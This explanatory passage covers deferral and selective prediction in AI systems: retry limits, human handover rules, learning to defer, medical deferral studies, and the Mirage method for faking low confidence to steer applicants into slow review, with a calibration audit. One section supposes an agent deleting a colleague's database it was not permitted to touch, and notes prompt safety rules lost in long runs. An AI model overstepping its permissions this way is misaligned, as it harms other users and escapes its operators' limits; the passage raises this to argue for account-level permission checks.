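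| Attempts allowed | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 14% |
| 3 | 48 | 15 | 24% |
| 10 | 49 | 34 | 41% |

The first few retries recover good results that the solver or the estimator missed. After that, nearly all the remaining tasks are ones the solver can't do, and each new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Under payoffs of (1, −1, 0), three attempts score 33 points, compared with 30 for one attempt and 15 for ten.

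Current estimators can be much weaker than the one in this example. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the standard review gave 72% of failed patches a score of at least 0.7. If each attempt and review were independent, an agent that could never solve the task would reach that score within three attempts 98% of the time. Real attempts at the same task tend to share errors, so the true figure would vary between tasks.

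A designer can limit the number of attempts and choose the threshold by running labelled tasks through the whole retry loop, because an error rate measured on single attempts doesn't apply to a system that retries. Another attempt is more likely to help if the agent has learned something new, such as which test failed, than if it only knows that its score was too low.

### Correct and permitted

An agent can be confident that an action will work without being allowed to take it. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent is 99.9% sure that deleting a colleague's old database would do it. The database isn't the user's to delete, but an agent following the decision rule would delete it anyway, because the rule uses only the probability of being right and the payoffs. Raising the penalty for errors wouldn't help, because the penalty applies only if the agent is wrong about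 the disk space.

A better confidence estimator does not reduce this problem. The designer needs a separate permission check, and the confidence threshold should apply only to actions that pass it. If the agent's account can read the colleague's files but not delete them, any attempt to delete them will fail, however confident the agent is.

Writing the limits into the prompt is less reliable than setting them on the account, especially in long runs. Agents often shorten the record of their earlier work to save space. *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can drop a safety rule given at the start, because the rule seems irrelevant to the task until the agent is about to break it. Limits on the account still apply when that happens.

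## Handing the case to a person

When an agent defers, a person decides the case, and that person can be wrong. In the help-desk study, Gupta assumed that people never make mistakes. If people misrouted one deferred ticket in ten, the average loss per ticket would rise from 0.47 to 0.62, halving the benefit of deferring. At about one in five, the help desk would do no better than if the classifier routed everything.

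### The deferral rule

Let p be the probability that the machine is right about a case, q the probability that the person is, and h the cost of the handover in points, including the person's time and any delay. The expected scores are

machine acts: p · s_cor + (1 − p) · s_inc

person decides: q · s_cor + (1 − q) · s_inc − h

The agent should hand over when the second is higher, which simplifies to

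(q − p) · (s_cor − s_inc) > h

Handing over a case makes sense only if the person's expected loss plus the loss from the handover itself is below the machine's expected loss. This is the usual rule for abstention with a penalty, except that the value of abstaining now varies from case to case because q does.

The table applies the rule to four cases. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −8, and handing the case to a person subtracts 0.5.

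| Machine right (p) | Person right (q) | Net gain from handing over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.95 | Machine acts |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.20 | Hand over |
| 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.13 | Hand over |
| 0.92 | 0.95 | −0.23 | Machine acts |

Any threshold on the machine's confidence treats the first two cases alike and the last two alike, so it gets one of each pair wrong. The machine is unsure about the first case because it is hard, but it is even harder for the person. Both would have a negative expected score, so if the decision can wait, it may be best to run another test before either decides.

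### Learning to defer

The rule uses both p and q, but a confidence estimator supplies only p. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, in which a model trains on a decision-maker's past decisions as well as the right answers. Earlier methods gave every rejection the same penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer is equivalent to these methods if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. In their example, a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment would normally pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

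The method was tested on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. In one test, the decision-maker was unreliable about younger defendants and less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, because the system learned to hand over mostly older defendants' cases. However, the decision-maker was a second neural network standing in for a person, and it was also given whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. That information gives away the answer in some cases, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real judges.

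Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the rule into a loss function for ordinary neural networks. The network has one output for each answer and an extra one for handing over, and together these outputs add up to 1. Let a_y be the output for the right answer and a_d the output for handing over. The loss on a training case is

−ln a_y if the expert got the case wrong

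−ln a_y − ln a_d if the expert got it right

Training therefore always rewards the right answer, but rewards handing over only on cases that the expert got right. At the minimum of this loss, the output for each answer is its probability of being right divided by 1 + q, where q is the probability that the expert is right, and the output for handing over is q / (1 + q). If the best answer has a probability of 0.60 and q is 0.55, the outputs are 0.39 for that answer and 0.35 for handing over, so the network answers. If q is 0.90 instead, they are 0.32 and 0.47, so it hands over. This version leaves out any penalty for handing over, which Mozannar and Sontag say is easy to add.

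A designer could instead estimate p and q with two separate models and compare the results. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail if the classifier is too simple for the whole task. In their example, the cases come from two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A classifier that can only draw a straight boundary probably does poorly on both groups if it trains on both. It could do well on the smaller group if it left the larger one to the expert.

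A specialised solver has the same advantage when it can abstain on part of its work. But joint training ties the classifier to one expert. If a doctor with different strengths takes over, the designer has to retrain the classifier, whereas a system with separate estimates needs only a new estimate of q.

### When the machine's confidence is enough

Estimating q requires records of a person's decisions on cases with known answers, and such records are often scarce. If a doctor has judged 20 cases of some kind and got 12 right, their true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. It would be easier to ignore q and hand over the cases with the lowest p.

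Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is safe. They studied image classifiers that can pass a case to a second classifier that uses more computation, but the mathematics also applies to a person. Confidence alone can match the full rule at every deferral rate if p and p − q rank the cases in the same order. This is true if the person is equally accurate on every case. Chow's rule covers the special case in which the person is always right.

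The condition can also hold when both the machine and the person do worse on hard cases. Suppose that from the easiest cases to the hardest, the machine's accuracy falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.60 and the person's from 0.97 to 0.85. The person's advantage grows from 0.02 to 0.25, so the cases where the machine is least confident are the right ones to hand over. If the person's accuracy fell to 0.55 instead, the person would do worse than the machine on the hardest cases, which a confidence threshold hands over first.

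Using only the first model's confidence to decide when to hand over a case works badly when the second decision-maker is a specialist. In one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' tests, a general image classifier could pass images to a larger one trained mostly on dogs. When the decision depended only on the general classifier's confidence, it also passed on difficult images of other things, which the dog specialist was bad at classifying. Also using the specialist's confidence gave clearly higher accuracy for the same number of handovers.

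The confidence rule also wastes handovers on cases that nobody can get right. For example, passing an ambiguous medical case to a doctor helps only if the doctor can order the missing test. Jitkrittum and colleagues produced cases with no predictable answer by giving random labels to some classes of training images. They found a similar weakness when the test images had a different mix of classes from the training images, because the larger classifier coped better with the change than the smaller one.

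A system that had to consult the specialist before deciding whether to hand over would save nothing, so Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the first classifier's output alone, when the specialist would be right and the first classifier wrong. The network did better than the confidence rule in all three situations. But when the specialist's training included more images from outside its specialty, its advantage was harder to predict, and the network did far better on its training cases than on new ones.

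### Adding deferral to a medical classifier

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. The system adds a deferral stage to an existing medical classifier. It learns from past cases when to rely on the classifier's confidence score and when to ask a clinician. For example, if clinicians were right on 90% of past cases with scores near 0.4 and the classifier was right on 70%, a new case with that score should go to a clinician.

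The breast cancer test used mammograms from a British screening programme in which two people read each image and a further review settles disagreements. Compared with that process, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, missed cancers at the same rate and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians' readings were already on file, so the results assume the clinicians would have judged the deferred images the same way if a machine had passed them on.

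A rule based only on the classifier's score also has to treat all cases with the same score alike, even if clinicians are good at some and bad at others. For this reason, Madras and colleagues couldn't use such a rule for their unreliable decision-maker, and gave the deferral stage access to the whole record.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that applies CoDoC's idea to liver scarring. The model was better than radiologists at diagnosing early scarring but worse at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 for separating the stages on the internal test set, and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets of patients.

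### More cases than reviewers can take

Suppose a hospital's reviewers can take 50 cases a day, but the threshold sends them 200. If the other 150 wait, the backlog after ten days is 1,500 cases, or 30 days of work. The designer has to change the threshold or choose which 50 cases the reviewers see. The table divides the 200 cases into three groups. A right answer has no loss, and the last column shows the loss avoided when a person decides instead of the machine.

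| Cases | Machine right | Person right | Loss if wrong | Machine's expected loss | Loss avoided per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 40 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Lowering the threshold until only 50 cases remain would select all 50 from the first group and avoid a loss of 25. Ranking the cases by the machine's expected loss would select the same group, because that ranking doesn't account for how little the person can improve on the machine in those cases. Picking 50 cases at random would avoid a loss of about 94. Ranking by the loss avoided would select the last group and avoid a loss of 160. If some cases take longer, the ranking should use the loss avoided per minute of review.

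Cases usually arrive one at a time, so the system can't wait until evening to rank them. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that limiting the share of cases deferred is equivalent to adding a fixed cost to each deferral. In the example, any cost between 2.5 and 3.2 would select exactly the last group. The designer can find this cost from recent cases, add it to h in the deferral rule, and raise it when the queue grows.

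Better estimates can also reduce the number of cases that need review. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of uncertainty to learning to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36% of patients with the measure and 69% without it, with the same F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

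### How people judge deferred cases

q has to be the person's accuracy on the deferred cases, measured after the handover. This can be very different from their accuracy on ordinary cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied the task of deciding whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti show an animal. Individual volunteers had agreed with the consensus on about 96% of images. The study gave 198 people recruited online 80 images that the AI system had deferred, chosen so that the AI's own guess was right on half of them. When shown no message about the AI, people were right on only 58.4%.

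Each person saw some of the images under each of four conditions, which varied in whether people were told that the AI had deferred and whether they were shown its guess. The two figures for when the guess was shown are approximate because they are calculated from published averages.

| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

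Telling people that the AI had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and looked harder, but showing them the AI's guess did harm. When the guess was wrong and the message didn't mention the deferral, accuracy fell to 41.9%, well below chance. People were more likely to follow the guess when they were unsure, and they tended to be unsure about the same images as the AI.

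Even the better results show little benefit from these handovers. When participants didn't see the AI's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The AI was right on 57.7% of all deferred images, so the participants would have been right on about 60%. They were new to the task, and experts might do better. The handovers would at least take little human time. Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferring 1% of images would require at most 3 hours of work a month, compared with 302 hours for checking every image.

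A message about deferral can also change which errors people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases based on real patients with severe breathing problems and asked how they would treat them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination. The clinicians first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

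The table covers only the conditions on which the system would abstain. (Each column comes from its own statistical model, so the error rates don't combine exactly into the accuracy.)

| What the clinician saw | Right treatment decisions | Treated without having the condition | Untreated despite having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
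| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions the AI did give predictions for. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't design the study to compare these groups.

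The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed. The system also chose which predictions to withhold by looking at the true diagnoses, which a real system can't do. Even so, a hospital can't safely take q from the accuracy of doctors working alone. It needs to measure how they do on deferred cases in the actual workflow, with the same message on the screen. It should also count missed and unnecessary treatments separately, because one can do much more harm than the other.

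### Pretended uncertainty

An organisation can also use deferral as an excuse to deny people a service. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender labels their cases "uncertain" and sends them to a slow review with burdensome requirements. Many applicants give up, and a regulator who counts rejections sees nothing unusual.

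Rabanser and colleagues showed that a lender could build this into its model. Their method, called Mirage, continues the model's training with a different target for the chosen group. With C possible answers, the target probability for the right one is

ε + (1 − ε) / C

where ε is a small number. With two answers and ε = 0.2, this is 0.60, so the model still gives the right answer but with low confidence. They tried it on loan data, targeting people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before and 93.7% after, so a check on accuracy would find nothing. But a rule that defers every case below 0.8 would send nearly all of them to review.

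Checking calibration reveals the manipulation, because answers with a stated confidence of about 60% are right far more often than that. In the proposed audit, the lender's model scores a set of labelled cases, and the auditor compares confidence with accuracy in each confidence bin. The auditor checks each bin because an overall average can hide a large error in a small group. In the loan test, the overall calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, while the error in the affected bin was 0.11.

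A dishonest lender could report false scores to the auditor, so the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove that the scores came from its model without revealing the model. Each proof took 0.42 seconds for the loan model. For a much larger model that estimates age from photographs, Rabanser and colleagues put the time at 333 seconds per photograph, so checking 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

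The audit can miss a group that is rare or absent in the auditor's cases. A failed audit also doesn't prove intent, since models can be underconfident by accident, as GPT-5-nano was on easy maths problems. And because the audit covers only the confidence scores, a lender with accurate scores could still set a stricter threshold for one group or review its deferred applications last. If code outside the model applies the threshold, an auditor can check it by reading that code. To detect delays, the auditor would have to compare how long each group's deferred applications wait and how many the lender eventually approves.
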